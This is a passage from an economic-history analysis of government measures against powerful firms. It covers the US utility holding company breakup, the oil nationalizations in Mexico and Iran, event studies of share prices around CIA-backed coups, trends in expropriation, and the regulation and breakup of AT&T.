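
- A registered company could own one integrated system, meaning a group of connected utilities in one region. It could keep another only under strict conditions.
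- It could have no more than two layers of holding companies above the local companies.
- It needed the SEC's approval to issue stocks or bonds, or to buy another utility.
- It had to provide services to its local companies at cost and could not borrow from them.
- It could not contribute money to candidates or political parties.

Holding companies that operated mainly in one state were largely exempt, since that state's commission could regulate them. Congress had made the companies small enough for existing regulators to handle, which is one remedy that Glaeser and Shleifer's model suggests for a firm too large to regulate. The same legislation gave a federal agency control over the price of wholesale electricity sold across state lines.

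### Restructuring by statute

Many holding companies refused to register, and opponents of the Act filed 58 lawsuits against it. But an unregistered company could not lawfully sell electricity across state lines or use the mail to sell its stocks and bonds. In 1938 the Supreme Court ruled against Electric Bond and Share, one of the largest groups, and upheld the duty to register. Most of the others then complied.

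The Court did not rule on the death sentence clause itself until 1946, in a case about the North American Company, a group of more than 80 corporations with interests in railroads, coal mines and amusement parks. The SEC had ordered it to keep only Union Electric in Missouri. The company argued that the order took its property without compensation, but the Court upheld the law. In a later case about a forced sale, *American Natural Gas Co. v. United States*, a court reasoned that requiring a company to dispose of something it could no longer lawfully own was not a taking of its property.

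In June 1941 there were still 147 registered holding companies, in 53 systems with 1,457 companies, according to *1941 Securities and Exchange Commission* (2013). The SEC had largely finished the restructuring by 1952, and by 1981 only twelve registered companies remained. Congress's audit office concluded that the SEC had reduced the geographic reach of holding companies, flattened the pyramids, and helped make the industry more financially stable (GAO 1977). It is hard to credit the Act alone for the greater stability, because the economy was also growing quickly after the war and other new laws had made it harder to deceive investors.

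The courts had broken up Standard Oil much faster, in about five years from the government's lawsuit to the distribution of shares, but they had dealt with only one company. To break up the utility holding companies under the Sherman Act, the government would have had to prove that each group had violated it. Under the 1935 Act, the SEC had to show only that a group's structure did not meet the new rules, even if its managers had behaved honestly.

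The SEC was also better placed than a court to design the new companies. The judges in the Standard Oil case had not rearranged the company's assets, but the SEC could consider whether the utilities in a region would work as a connected system. It let holding companies propose their own plans and could impose one if a company refused or its plan was inadequate. It then supervised the companies that remained. But Congress gave it these powers only after a seven-year investigation, a wave of bankruptcies and one of the hardest legislative fights of Roosevelt's first term.

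### Repeal

A permanent law can outlast the conditions that produced it. In the early 1980s the SEC itself asked Congress to repeal the Act, arguing that the breakup was complete, that other laws now protected investors, and that state commissions had become much stronger. State regulators disagreed. Wisconsin's utility commission chairman told Congress that the states would have to review holding companies that might be "half a continent away", probably without enough expert staff.

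In 1995 the SEC staff suggested a compromise that would repeal the limits on what holding companies could own but let regulators keep examining their accounts. By then enforcement was loosening. In July 2005 the GAO reported that, over the previous two decades, SEC staff had let investors acquire more and more rights to approve or block utilities' decisions without registering as holding companies.

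Congress repealed the Act later that year, so a holding company could once again own unconnected utilities in distant states. But the replacement law, described in the Congressional Research Service's *The Repeal of the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935*, gave state and federal energy regulators a legal right to see the books of holding companies and their affiliates. Those books had been out of the states' reach in the 1920s.

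## Nationalizations and the companies that fought them, 1938 to 1980

Congress broke up the utility holding companies but left the pieces in private hands. Other governments took companies over. Mexico seized most of its oil industry in 1938, Britain bought out its coal, rail and electricity companies in the late 1940s, and Iran nationalized its oil in 1951 but lost control of it after a coup in 1953. A government that takes over a company still needs the staff, customers and lenders the company depended on, and the former owners may be able to keep them away.

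### Mexico, 1938

*The Empire Struck Back* (Maurer, 2011) found that Mexico more than fully compensated the foreign oil companies it expropriated, and that the oil workers gained little. Mexicans nonetheless remember the expropriation as a victory over foreign capital, and the companies did lose their oilfields for good, because their own workers sided with the government.

Mexican Eagle, a subsidiary of Royal Dutch/Shell, produced over 60% of Mexico's oil and American companies about 30%, according to the U.S. State Department's *Mexican Expropriation of Foreign Oil, 1938*. In November 1936 the oil workers' union demanded higher wages, paid holidays, and control over hiring for all but 110 positions in the industry. President Lázaro Cárdenas appointed a commission, which reported that the companies could afford another $7.3 million a year. The Federal Labor Board awarded the workers that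 amount, and in March 1938 the Supreme Court upheld the award.

The companies said they could not pay. They reported total profits of $3.7 million for 1936, while the government put the figure at $15.4 million. *The Empire Struck Back* explains why the American companies were willing to risk expropriation. Salt water was flooding their older fields, Mexican output had fallen every year from 1921 to 1933, and the one promising new field, Poza Rica, was in Mexican Eagle's hands. The companies also wanted to deter unions in other countries, such as Venezuela, from making similar demands. In early 1938 the companies offered $6.5 million, provided they kept full control of staffing. By then the two sides were quite close on wages, so the dispute was largely about who could hire and fire.

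As a strike deadline approached, workers seized derricks, refineries and rail lines and boarded three British-owned tankers at Tampico, according to TIME's *MEXICO*. On 18 March Cárdenas announced on the radio that the government was taking over 17 British and American companies. The strike was due to begin less than two hours later, AP (1938) reported. Mexican workers kept the fields running for the government, which soon put the fields under a new state company, Pemex.

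The companies then organized an embargo on Mexican oil, the British government boycotted it, and Mexico's oil exports fell by half. But American, Belgian and Dutch courts refused to stop shipments of the expropriated oil, and a French appeals court made Mexican Eagle pay damages to distributors whose oil it had tied up for ten months. Mexico bartered oil to Germany and Italy, and growing demand at home absorbed much of the rest.

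Mexico was more vulnerable to the US government. In 1936 it earned 24% of its revenue from silver, twice what it earned from oil taxes, and it sold silver directly to the US Treasury. After the expropriation, Secretary of State Cordell Hull persuaded the Treasury to suspend these purchases. According to the State Department, Hull soon had to back down because the Treasury and the American ambassador objected. Maurer gives more weight to the sanctions, and to anti-Mexican bills in Congress that Hull used as a threat but did not let pass.

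Once war had begun in Europe, Washington pressed the companies to settle too. In 1942 Mexico agreed to pay several American companies about $29 million. The British settlement came after the war, when Mexico was seeking $150 million in American credits and Washington told Mexico it had to settle with Mexican Eagle first. Mexico agreed to $81.5 million and had paid $132.8 million by 1962. Allowing for delay and inflation, those payments were worth $43.6 million in 1938, about three and a half times the company's total stock market value in 1936. The comparison probably overstates how well the company did, because it did not win the right to drill the government's part of Poza Rica until 1937. Even so, Mexico paid generously because it badly needed foreign capital.

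### Iran, 1951 to 1953

The Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, which later became BP, had a concession in southern Iran that was due to run until 1993. The British government owned most of its shares. *The Oil Issue in Iran* (Painter and Brew, 2023) reports that from 1933 to 1948 the company made net profits of £115 million, paid £118 million in tax to Britain, and paid Iran £69 million. Britain therefore had little reason to restrain the company, just as it had little reason to restrain the East India Company when it shared in that company's revenues from Bengal.

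The company protected its position by bribing newspaper editors and members of Iran's parliament, the Majlis. Iran's finance minister wanted to split the profits equally, as Venezuela had done with the oil companies there. An equal split would have cost Anglo-Iranian more than it cost American companies, which could subtract foreign taxes from their tax bills at home. In 1949 Anglo-Iranian offered to raise its royalty from four shillings a ton to six and to pay Iran more from its reserves and dividends, but left the concession otherwise unchanged. Nationalists in the Majlis kept the offer from coming to a vote. In March 1951 the Majlis voted to nationalize the industry, and the next month it chose the movement's leader, Mohammad Mosaddeq, as prime minister.

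Most of the company's British staff left in August. Mosaddeq wanted the 300 or so who remained to work for the new National Iranian Oil Company. When they did not, his government told them to leave the country by 4 October, according to The Mossadegh Project's *Text of Premier Mossadegh’s Order (Sept. 1951)*.

Iran now had one of the world's largest refineries but almost no customers. The other big oil companies had their own concessions to protect and stayed away. *First Full Statement On Situation In Iran* (Norouzi, 2025) describes how Anglo-Iranian replaced the lost supplies by increasing production at its refineries elsewhere. Iranian output fell from 242 million barrels in 1950 to 10.6 million in 1952, according to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia. Mexico had been able to use much of its oil at home, but Iran's home market was far too small for that. Although the Iranian government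 controlled everything the company had in Iran, it needed customers sooner than the company needed Iranian oil.

In August 1953 the CIA and British intelligence organized a coup that removed Mosaddeq and left the shah with much greater power. The CIA's own documents confirm its role (Byrne (2013), in *CIA Confirms Role in 1953 Iran Coup*). The historian Arash Azizi notes that some writers have tried to shift more of the responsibility onto Iranians, but that scholars have firmly rebutted them.

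Historians disagree about why the Americans did it. Ervand Abrahamian, whose book is the subject of Manara Magazine's *Book Review* (2022), thinks the main reason was the nationalization of oil. *The Collapse Narrative* (2019) argues that American officials feared Iran was about to collapse. The two explanations overlap, because the loss of oil exports was a major cause of the economic crisis that worried American officials.

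Britain had hoped to return Anglo-Iranian to its old position. *Divvying Up the Loot* (Norouzi and Norouzi, 2019) recounts that Iranians were too hostile to Britain for that, and in 1954 the company had to share the oil with American and other firms in a consortium. Anglo-Iranian had asked the United States for protection, and American companies took a large part of its business.

### Britain, 1945 to 1951

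While Britain was fighting nationalization in Iran, it was finishing a large programme of nationalization at home. The Labour government elected in 1945 took over the coal mines at the start of 1947, the railways a year later, and the electricity companies in April 1948. Parliament passed a separate Act for each industry. Railway shareholders received government stock in amounts based on the market price of their shares, and a tribunal valued the coal industry at about £165 million.

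The owners complained about the terms but did not close the mines or stop the trains. They could hardly have done so, since the miners' union had wanted nationalization for decades, most managers were happy to work for the new public boards, and coal was so scarce that customers would buy it from anyone. Compensation also made the owners less inclined to fight, as it had for American railroad owners in 1917, and they had no foreign government to turn to. Anglo-Iranian's shareholders, by contrast, had their own government ready to act against Iran. The U.S. State Department's published papers on the Iranian dispute refer repeatedly to Britain's coal Act, presumably as a possible model for compensating Anglo-Iranian.

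### Guatemala and the share prices of expropriated companies

The United Fruit Company grew bananas in Guatemala and owned most of the country's railroads and nearly all of its ports. In 1952 President Jacobo Arbenz's government passed a land reform, and over the next two years the government took more than 400,000 acres from the company. When the Supreme Court ordered the reform halted, Guatemala's congress voted to impeach the judges. Dube, Kaplan and Naidu, in *Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information*, write that United Fruit lobbied Washington to treat the reform as communism. They list three senior U.S. officials with close ties to the company, including the director of the CIA, Allen Dulles, whom they describe as a former member of its board.

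In June 1954 about 150 men with American backing invaded Guatemala from Honduras, and Arbenz's government fell nine days later. Carlos Castillo Armas, the CIA's candidate to replace him, returned United Fruit's property.

Dube and colleagues studied what such coups were worth to the companies and whether investors learned of them in advance. They looked for CIA operations that met three conditions: the agency had tried to change the government, the planning documents were now public, and the government had taken property from a company listed on a stock exchange. They found five, in Iran, Guatemala, the Congo, Cuba and Chile. The Congo fits least well, since its prime minister, Patrice Lumumba, had not yet nationalized the Belgian copper company Union Minière. The company and the Belgian government were backing the secession of the province where it mined.

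From the documents the researchers extracted 22 secret decisions, such as Winston Churchill's approval of the Iranian coup on 1 July 1953. They counted decisions to cancel an operation as bad news for the company. They also calculated each company's *exposure*, the value of the assets it had lost divided by its stock market value before the nationalizing government came to power. Anglo-Iranian's exposure was 31% and United Fruit's in Guatemala was 15%. They then estimated:

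daily change in share price = effect of the wider market + γ × exposure × D + unexplained part

Here D is 1 on the day of an authorization and the next three trading days, and 0 on other days. The daily effect on a company with an exposure of 100% is γ, so the effect over four days is 4γ. This four-day effect averaged 9.4%, with a standard error of 2.7 percentage points, and the effect grew to 13.4% over sixteen days. The average company had an exposure of 18%, so actual share prices rose by about 1.6% over the four days.

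The table shows the estimates for a company with 100% exposure. An asterisk marks results statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Country | Four days from an authorization | First day of the new government |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | +7.4%* | +7.0% |
| Guatemala | +16.5%* | +22.7%* |
| Congo | +22.7% | +8.7% |
| Chile | +1.7% | +6.1%* |
| Cuba | −1.4% | −5.5%* (end of the failed invasion) |

Since 22 decisions is a small sample, the researchers also checked how unusual the returns were for these companies. After 18 of the 22 decisions, the return was above its normal median, which would happen by chance less than 0.4% of the time. When they moved the dates by up to 40 days in either direction, the effect never exceeded 4%. It rose to 12.5% when they dropped every day on which the *New York Times* had mentioned both the country and its leader, so ordinary news does not seem to explain it.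 In Cuba, the invasion plans had leaked so widely that investors could learn little from a secret authorization, or perhaps they expected the invasion to fail.

In the four successful coups, about three-quarters of the total gain came from the secret authorizations, before the coup. That share is less certain than the basic result. The Iran figure compounds a thirteen-day gain for each of three approvals, but the approvals fell within about three weeks of one another, so some days count twice.

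The study is good evidence that secret information reached the market and that investors expected the coups to benefit the companies. It does not show who traded, or that commercial interests decided American policy. Dube and colleagues' claim that successful coups always restored the companies' property is too simple, because Anglo-Iranian had to share its oil, and Chile's military government kept the large copper mines in state ownership and paid compensation.

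Companies did sometimes ask for help directly. The telephone company ITT, which had holdings in Chile, offered the CIA $1 million to use against President Salvador Allende. A company that can call on a stronger foreign state can escape a weaker government's control, although it then depends more on that state.

### How the oil states gained control

In 1951 one oil producer challenged the companies, which could buy oil elsewhere. By the early 1970s demand had used up most of the world's spare capacity, and many producers were asking for control at once. *The Changing Attitudes in the World Oil Community* (Ghobashy, 1974) observes that in the past, governments that could not or would not pay prompt compensation had often faced retaliation encouraged by the companies, but that both sides had since come to react differently.

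Governments had also prepared better than Mosaddeq could. Before Iraq nationalized the main foreign company in 1972, it got Soviet help to develop an oilfield of its own. It also offered France special terms so that at least one large Western buyer would stay. By the time Venezuela took over its oil industry in 1976, Venezuelans already held most of the jobs, including many senior ones. The new state company kept the old firms' organizations largely intact and hired the former owners for technical help.

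Saudi Arabia moved more slowly. In 1973 it bought a quarter of Aramco, the American-owned company that produced its oil. It raised its share to 60% the next year and had paid for the rest by 1980. The American partners kept buying much of the oil. Neither side wanted to end the relationship, because the partners needed Saudi crude for their refineries and the Saudis needed the partners' engineers and customers.

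Staff and customers could restrain a company only under certain conditions. Mexico's oil workers wanted the government to take over, and Venezuela's were willing to stay. Iran could not replace the customers that Anglo-Iranian kept away.

### How often governments nationalized, and when

The political scientist Stephen Kobrin compiled the standard count of expropriations by developing countries, which initially covered 1960 to 1979. He counted an "act" whenever a government forced out one or more foreign firms in a single industry in a given year. An extension of his data contains 598 acts from 1960 to 1985 across 79 countries. Of the more than 300 governments that held power in those countries over the period, 28 accounted for 374 of the acts. The number of acts peaked in the mid-1970s and had fallen steeply by the end of the decade.

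The count gives the seizure of one small factory the same weight as the seizure of a country's whole oil industry. Adding up the property taken would be better, but the US audit office found it virtually impossible to get complete figures even for American investments (GAO's *Nationalizations and Expropriations of U.S. Direct Private Foreign Investment*).

Kobrin expected the decline to continue, partly because governments had become better at controlling foreign firms through taxes and regulation and had less need to own them. *The Demise of Expropriation as an Instrument of LDC Policy 1980-1992* (LDC stands for less developed country) extended the count and found that he had been right. It concluded that expropriation was unlikely to return soon as a source of conflict, since many governments were now selling off state companies and protecting foreign investors by law. But oil nationalizations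 returned in the 2000s along with high oil prices. VoxEU reports that ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips abandoned multibillion-dollar projects in Venezuela in 2007.

An earlier version of Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin's *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (2011) covered 73 nationalizations in the oil industry from 1960 to 2002. It found that governments were more likely to nationalize when the oil price was above its long-run trend and when few institutions could restrain the ruler. Individual countries were also more likely to nationalize at times when their own institutions were weaker.

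When the price is high, a government could raise taxes and leave the more efficient company in charge. Guriev and colleagues argue that high prices can still lead to seizure because no outside court can hold a government to a tax agreement. The agreement lasts only while the government expects to do better by keeping it.

A simplified example shows why a government might be tempted to seize an oil field. Suppose a company produces 10 million barrels a year at a cost of $20 a barrel and pays 60% of its profits in tax. A state company's costs would be $30 a barrel. If the government seizes the field, it gets all of this year's profit, but it has to run the field itself for the next ten years, when the price is $40 a barrel.

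| Millions of dollars | Price this year $40 | Price this year $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Company's profit this year | 200 | 800 |
| Tax the government would get anyway | 120 | 480 |
| Extra gain from seizure this year | 80 | 320 |
| Loss over the next ten years (10 × 20) | 200 | 200 |
| Net result of seizure | −120 | +120 |

The yearly loss of $20 million is the $120 million in tax minus the $100 million that the state company would earn. A temporary high price makes seizure worthwhile even though the state loses money later. A ruler who expects to lose office soon has even less reason to worry about those losses, though a court or legislature may be able to stop the seizure.

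"Weak institutions" covers more than a lack of democracy. *Democracy and Expropriations* (Christensen 2010) separates competition for power from constraints on those who hold it. Its model predicts that where competition is low, increasing it will at first make expropriation more likely. This fits Iran, where nationalization was popular and a more open parliament made it harder for the shah to accept the company's terms.

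### What changed under state ownership

Guriev and colleagues write that multinational oil companies produce more efficiently than state companies, and that past expropriations have reduced output and national income. Iran is a poor test of state ownership, because the boycott would have ruined any owner. In Mexico, the former American fields kept declining under Pemex, but they had already been declining for years before the nationalization. The Poza Rica field did better, although Pemex needed American loans to expand production there.

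The Mexican government did not get much richer from the expropriation. Adjusted for inflation, its oil revenue, excluding taxes on fuel sales, exceeded the earlier level in only one of the first eight years afterward, 1941. In 1940 it had to give Pemex a 60-million-peso subsidy.

The oil workers had more reason to be disappointed. The government refused to let the union run the industry, and Pemex never fully carried out the labour award that had started the conflict. When the union demanded the full award in 1940, Cárdenas asked the workers to let Pemex suspend it until the company had paid for the expropriation and modernized its equipment. That November a labour ruling allowed Pemex to dismiss workers hired since the expropriation and to cut the pay of those earning over 700 pesos a month. The working week had fallen from 44 hours to 40, but by 1944 workers' real pay was about what it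 had been in 1937. Because the government was now their employer, the workers could no longer ask it to side with them against the company, as they could before the expropriation.

British nationalization gave the government a similar combination of powers, but voters and Parliament could still take them away. Labour nationalized most of the steel industry in February 1951 and lost the election that October, and the Conservatives returned most of the industry to private owners over the following years. Parliament had less influence over daily management, which it left to the public boards.

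Nationalization disperses power when it takes a company from owners who can buy or intimidate politicians and gives it to a government that other people can restrain. Iran's 1951 nationalization might have done this. The company had been bribing legislators, and the legislature took its property, though Mosaddeq's critics question how democratic he was. After the coup, the shah dominated the government that received Iran's growing oil revenue. He no longer had to bargain with taxpayers for most of his money, and the legislature could do little to restrain him.

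If Guriev and colleagues are right, such a concentration of power is a common risk, because the governments most likely to seize an oil industry are often those with weak checks on their power at home. Public stakes in AI companies would raise the same problem, since they would add to the power of whichever government held the shares.

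## The Bell telephone monopoly, 1913 to 1996

In August 1918 the US government, which was already running the railroads, took over the telephone system. It gave it back a year later. Over seven decades the government also accepted promises from the telephone company, regulated its prices, made it share its patents, and in 1984 broke it up. The measures before the breakup all left the company in control of the local lines, which it used to keep competitors out.

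American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T) and its subsidiaries made up the Bell System. By 1974 its local companies provided more than 85% of local telephone service. Its Long Lines division had 85% of the long-distance market, and its manufacturing arm, Western Electric, had 82% of the market for telephone equipment. Bell Laboratories did its research. The Bell System had a million employees, and Watzinger and Schnitzer calculate that its revenue was a larger share of the American economy than Apple's was in 2020.

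### Promises and a year under the Post Office

After Alexander Graham Bell's basic patent expired in 1894, independent companies opened local exchanges across the country. AT&T began buying them, and in 1909 it bought about 30% of Western Union, the main telegraph company. In 1913 the government filed an antitrust suit against AT&T. Congress was considering nationalizing the long-distance network at the time, according to *100th Anniversary of the Kingsbury Commitment*.

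AT&T settled that December with a letter, later known as the Kingsbury Commitment. Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance* lists its three promises: AT&T would sell its Western Union shares, buy no competing telephone company if the Interstate Commerce Commission objected, and let independent exchanges connect to its long-distance lines. President Woodrow Wilson told his attorney general that it was "very gratifying" to see the company volunteer to adjust to competition (Wilson 1913, *Woodrow Wilson to James Clark McReynolds*).

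The promises did little to weaken AT&T. It could keep buying local systems if it sold an equal share of lines, as the Mackinac Center's *When did telecommunications regulation take root?* points out. Connecting the independents may even have helped AT&T, because a local company that could use Bell's long-distance lines had less reason to help build a rival network.

The Post Office ran the telephones from 1 August 1918 to 1 August 1919, and the owners received compensation, as the railroads' owners did. AT&T proposed terms on 4 October 1918, and the Postmaster General issued an order the next day. After the company returned to private control, state commissions regulated its local rates and federal regulators regulated its long-distance rates. Both used much the same cost-based method as for electric companies. From 1934 the federal regulator was the Federal Communications Commission (FCC).

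### Why rivals needed Bell's lines

A long-distance call from St. Louis to Chicago traveled over a local line in each city and a link between them. A competitor could build the link, but it could not afford to run a new wire to every home and office in both cities. The owner of the local lines could therefore refuse to connect the competitor or charge it too much.

Suppose Bell charges its customers 50 cents for a call, and the link between the cities costs anyone 20 cents to provide. If Bell charges a competitor 35 cents for the two local connections, the competitor spends 55 cents on a call that Bell sells for 50, and so loses money even if its link is as efficient as Bell's. Bell's long-distance division can pay the same 35 cents without hurting Bell as a whole, because the money goes to another part of the company.

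Equipment makers had a similar problem. A telephone is useless unless the telephone company lets the customer connect it to the network. The main buyers of larger equipment, such as switches, were Bell's own local companies, which bought mostly from Western Electric.

Price regulation may have given Bell more reason to exclude competitors. Commissions limited what Bell could earn from local service, but it could use its local lines to win business in less tightly regulated markets. Western Electric could also overcharge the local Bell companies at their customers' expense, as electric holding companies had done with their utilities. The FCC was supposed to prevent such abuses, so Watzinger and Schnitzer consider it debatable whether Bell had this incentive.

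Bell defended its monopoly as serving the public interest. It charged more than cost for long-distance calls, business lines and city service, and used the profits to keep residential, rural and local service cheap. A competitor could take the profitable customers and leave Bell with the rest. The Federal Judicial Center's *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"* explains that AT&T expected local rates to rise if it had to compete on long distance. AT&T was right about that, but keeping local service cheap did not require one company to make all the telephones.

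### Why regulation did not open the network

Until 1968 Bell barred customers from attaching equipment that a telephone company had not supplied. That year the FCC struck down the ban in its Carterfone decision, but said Bell could set reasonable standards to protect the network. Bell responded by requiring customers who used other companies' equipment to lease a protective device from Bell.

The evidence reviewed by Harold Greene, the judge who later tried the government's case, tended to show that these devices were unnecessary, expensive and often late or unavailable (Greene (1981), in *United States v. American Tel. & Tel. Co*). Bell could have tested and certified other companies' equipment instead, but opposed this because it feared for its revenues and market position. Bell never found evidence that the network needed the devices. When Greene wrote, Bell had not yet presented its own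 case, and he acknowledged serious questions about whether some of its competitors had failed because of bad products or bad management. By 1979, eleven years after the Carterfone decision, an FCC registration programme had made the devices unnecessary.

The FCC sometimes held back competition in long-distance service. In 1969 it let a small company, MCI, sell private lines between St. Louis and Chicago, mainly to businesses with offices in both cities. It then rejected MCI's plan to offer ordinary long-distance calls, but a federal appeals court overruled the FCC in 1977. Even after the court required Bell to connect MCI's calls, Bell's local companies could charge competitors more for connections than they charged Long Lines, Bell's own long-distance division.

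Kauper, the official who filed the 1974 suit, recalls in his memoir *The AT&T Case* (2009) that FCC commissioners and staff told him AT&T was "unregulatable" and that the only people who fully understood the company worked for it. The FCC struggled to keep up as Bell answered each ruling with a new obstacle, and it had only limited power over Western Electric's prices. Kauper's department had trouble hiring outside economists because so many had ties to Bell Laboratories. Regulators could check Bell's accounts and set a price for a local call, but to open the network they had to decide whether Bell's technical objections were genuine, and for that they depended on Bell's engineers.

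### The free patents of 1956

The Justice Department sued in 1949 to separate Western Electric from AT&T. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) describes how the Defense Department, which relied on Bell Laboratories for weapons research, helped AT&T get the case frozen in 1952, during the Korean War. The defense secretary then warned that separating Western Electric would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation". The attorney general asked AT&T to suggest concessions that would do it no real injury, and in June 1954 AT&T sent him a list.

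The consent decree of January 1956 largely followed that list. Bell kept Western Electric but had to license its existing patents free of charge to almost anyone who asked, and its later patents for a reasonable fee. It also had to stay out of any business other than telecommunications. The decree made 7,820 patents free to use, about 1.3% of all American patents then in force. A congressional subcommittee later called the decree "devoid of merit".

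Watzinger and colleagues tested whether free licences led other companies to invent more. A new patent has to cite the earlier patents it builds on, so they counted how often other companies' patents cited Bell's. To estimate what would have happened without the decree, they matched 4,533 Bell patents from before 1949 with 70,180 patents held by others. The matched patents came from the same year and field of technology and had the same number of citations up to 1949.

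From 1949 to 1954 the two groups received almost the same number of citations. Bell's patents pulled ahead in 1955, when companies could already have known that free licences were coming, and the gap closed around 1960, as the patents expired. Over the first five years, citations from other companies rose by 17%, or around 1,000 citations. The rise was 32% among start-ups and individual inventors but about 6% among large, established companies. Companies that gained nothing from the decree did not start citing Bell's patents more, so the rise is less likely to reflect growing interest in Bell's fields.

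The researchers found no increase in telecommunications equipment, the industry the lawsuit was about. The whole gain came from other fields, where 58% of Bell's patents had their main use. A company could now copy a Bell switch for free, but it still had to sell the switch to a local Bell company that bought from Western Electric. In electronics, Bell didn't make the products or control the customers. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, credited the 1949 lawsuit with letting the commercial semiconductor industry get started.

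Citations are an imperfect measure, since patent examiners add some of them and many inventions are never patented. But these problems affect the matched patents too, and they do not explain why only companies outside telecommunications benefited. Conduct remedies can evidently do a lot of good without solving the problem that led to the lawsuit. But Kauper thinks it was a mistake for this one to keep Bell out of the computer business, where it might have competed with IBM.

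### The pressure on William Baxter

Kauper recommended a second lawsuit in 1974. He had promised AT&T's lawyers that they could make their case to the attorney general, William Saxbe, before anyone decided whether to sue. But Saxbe opened the meeting by telling them he intended to sue, and the department filed suit that afternoon, 20 November. It accused Bell of monopolizing telephone service and equipment in violation of section 2 of the Sherman Act, and asked the court to separate Western Electric and the local companies from AT&T.

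Legal disputes delayed the case for years, and the trial began in January 1981, days before Ronald Reagan became president. The outgoing head of the antitrust division had nearly agreed to a settlement under which AT&T would have given up three local companies and 40% of Western Electric. His successor, William Baxter, a Stanford law professor, rejected it. Baxter thought that a company with both regulated and unregulated businesses would always be tempted to use steady profits from the regulated business to undercut competitors in the unregulated one. He wanted the two to have different owners, and vowed to "litigate it to the eyeballs" (Time's *The Justice Department ends its antitrust cases with AT&T and IBM*).

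Much of Reagan's cabinet wanted the Justice Department to drop its antitrust case against AT&T. Defense secretary Caspar Weinberger argued that a breakup would endanger military communications, and commerce secretary Malcolm Baldrige wanted Congress to decide telecommunications policy. Commerce officials also thought the country needed an intact AT&T to compete with Japan. A cabinet task force that excluded the Justice Department recommended that Reagan order the case dropped.

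AT&T offered as evidence a Defense Department study claiming that national defence required Bell to remain a regulated monopoly. In *United States v. American Tel. and Tel. Co* (1981), Greene, of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, found that the department had relied almost entirely on AT&T for the technical parts, and that nobody seemed to have made any real effort to check them. He admitted the study because the department had held the same opinion since at least 1956, but gave it less weight than he would have given an independent study. Like the FCC, the department depended on AT&T for the knowledge it needed to judge the company.

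Baxter refused to drop the case, and he had some luck. Reagan's chief of staff, James Baker, worried about how it would look if the president killed an antitrust suit, which Kauper attributes partly to Watergate. Baxter's two superiors in the department could not overrule him because they had recused themselves over conflicts of interest, according to History of Computer Communications' *The AT&T Settlement*. Kauper agrees that the attorney general, William French Smith, had recused himself, and thinks Smith would probably have dismissed the case otherwise. The Federal Judicial Center says instead that Smith supported Baxter to protect the department's independence.

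On 11 September 1981 Greene refused AT&T's request to dismiss the case. He wrote that the government's evidence showed Bell had long been breaking antitrust law, and in several different ways. The ruling made it much harder for the White House to call the case baseless, though it was not a final verdict.

### Why Bell agreed to break itself up

AT&T's executives now expected to lose and cared most about keeping Western Electric and Bell Laboratories. The local companies were less profitable, and would be worth even less if competition ended the subsidies from long distance. Giving up the local companies would let AT&T keep the businesses it valued and escape the 1956 ban on selling computers. AT&T had also hoped Congress would pass a friendlier law. The Senate passed one in October 1981, but opposition in the House made it unlikely to survive.

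The two sides announced a settlement on 8 January 1982. After a public review, Greene approved it with several changes, including one that let the local companies keep the profitable Yellow Pages. On 1 January 1984 AT&T gave up its 22 local companies, by then grouped into seven regional ones (Congressional Research Service, *Restructuring the U.S. Domestic Telephone Industry*, 1984). The regional companies had to offer every long-distance carrier equal connections and could not make telephone equipment or enter the long-distance market.

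Bell had a million employees, which gave it political influence but no way to defy a court. Its wires and exchanges were fixed in place, and it could not operate without licences, customers and investors in the United States. Not all its managers supported it. Officials at the local companies had complained to the Justice Department that they could not connect other manufacturers' equipment, and one executive greeted independence with Martin Luther King's words "free at last".

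The company also drew up the reorganization plan itself. It already kept its local companies separate from its other businesses, so the place to divide it was obvious. In *AT&T*, Kwoka and Ndungu (2026) argue that the quick and fairly painless breakup disproves the common claim that companies of this kind are too complicated to split. Kauper is more doubtful that such a breakup could be repeated, because few companies have such convenient divisions and AT&T had chosen to cooperate.

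### What happened to invention

Many people feared that the breakup would ruin Bell Laboratories, where scientists had invented the transistor and the solar cell. Others hoped that competitors would invent more once they could sell to the local companies. Watzinger and Schnitzer used patents to compare the two effects.

As in their work on Standard Oil, they compared the affected technologies with closely related ones. This time they counted a technology group as telecommunications if Bell had received at least five patents in it between 1965 and 1974. Within the transmission of digital information, for example, data switching networks counted as telecommunications because Bell had 22 patents there, while cryptography, with only one, served as a comparison. They compared 232 telecommunications groups with 6,144 others from the same branches of technology.

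Their method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison groups from the change in the telecommunications groups:

effect of the breakup = (telecommunications patents after − before) − (comparison patents after − before)

Anything that raised patenting equally in both, such as a growing economy, does not affect the result. The result measures the effect of the breakup if patenting in the two would otherwise have changed by the same amount. This assumption is plausible because it had done so from 1970 until the settlement.

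| Measure | Estimated change after the breakup |
|---|---|
| American patents in telecommunications, 1982–1990 | +19.0% (95% confidence interval 7.0% to 31.1%) |
| The same, without patents by Bell and its successors | +20.8% (7.7% to 34.0%) |
| Patents by Bell and its successors | about −24% |
| Bell patents among the most cited 10% in their field | about +37% |

The first row amounts to 1,065 extra patents a year, or 2.6% of all American patents at the time. Companies that held patents before 1981 accounted for 63% of the increase, so it seems that many inventors were ready to compete but had little chance of selling to Bell.

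To estimate how many patents Bell would have filed without the breakup, the researchers combined the patent counts of IBM, Kodak and General Electric in proportions that matched Bell's record up to 1981. Bell's successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year than this estimate. The comparison may exaggerate Bell's decline, because the government dropped an antitrust case against IBM on the day AT&T settled, which may have encouraged IBM to patent more. For the most-cited patents, the researchers made a separate estimate, mostly from other companies, and Bell's successors exceeded it. Work done at Bell Laboratories between 1982 and 1990 later won four Nobel Prizes, so the fears for its basic research were probably exaggerated.

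Bell's local companies also began buying more equipment from other suppliers. Western Electric supplied 92% of their equipment in 1982 and 58% in 1986. The number of American companies making telephone equipment rose from 259 to 403 between 1982 and 1987.

Patents show that someone disclosed something new, but not whether it was useful or reached a customer. Companies may also patent more without inventing more when they face more competitors, and a new federal court for patent appeals made patents more attractive from 1982. To check whether research had increased, Watzinger and Schnitzer looked at research budgets. Among telecommunications companies outside the Bell System, research spending rose from 4% of sales to about 6% in 1983 and outpaced that of related industries. The companies therefore seem to have increased their research as well as their patenting.

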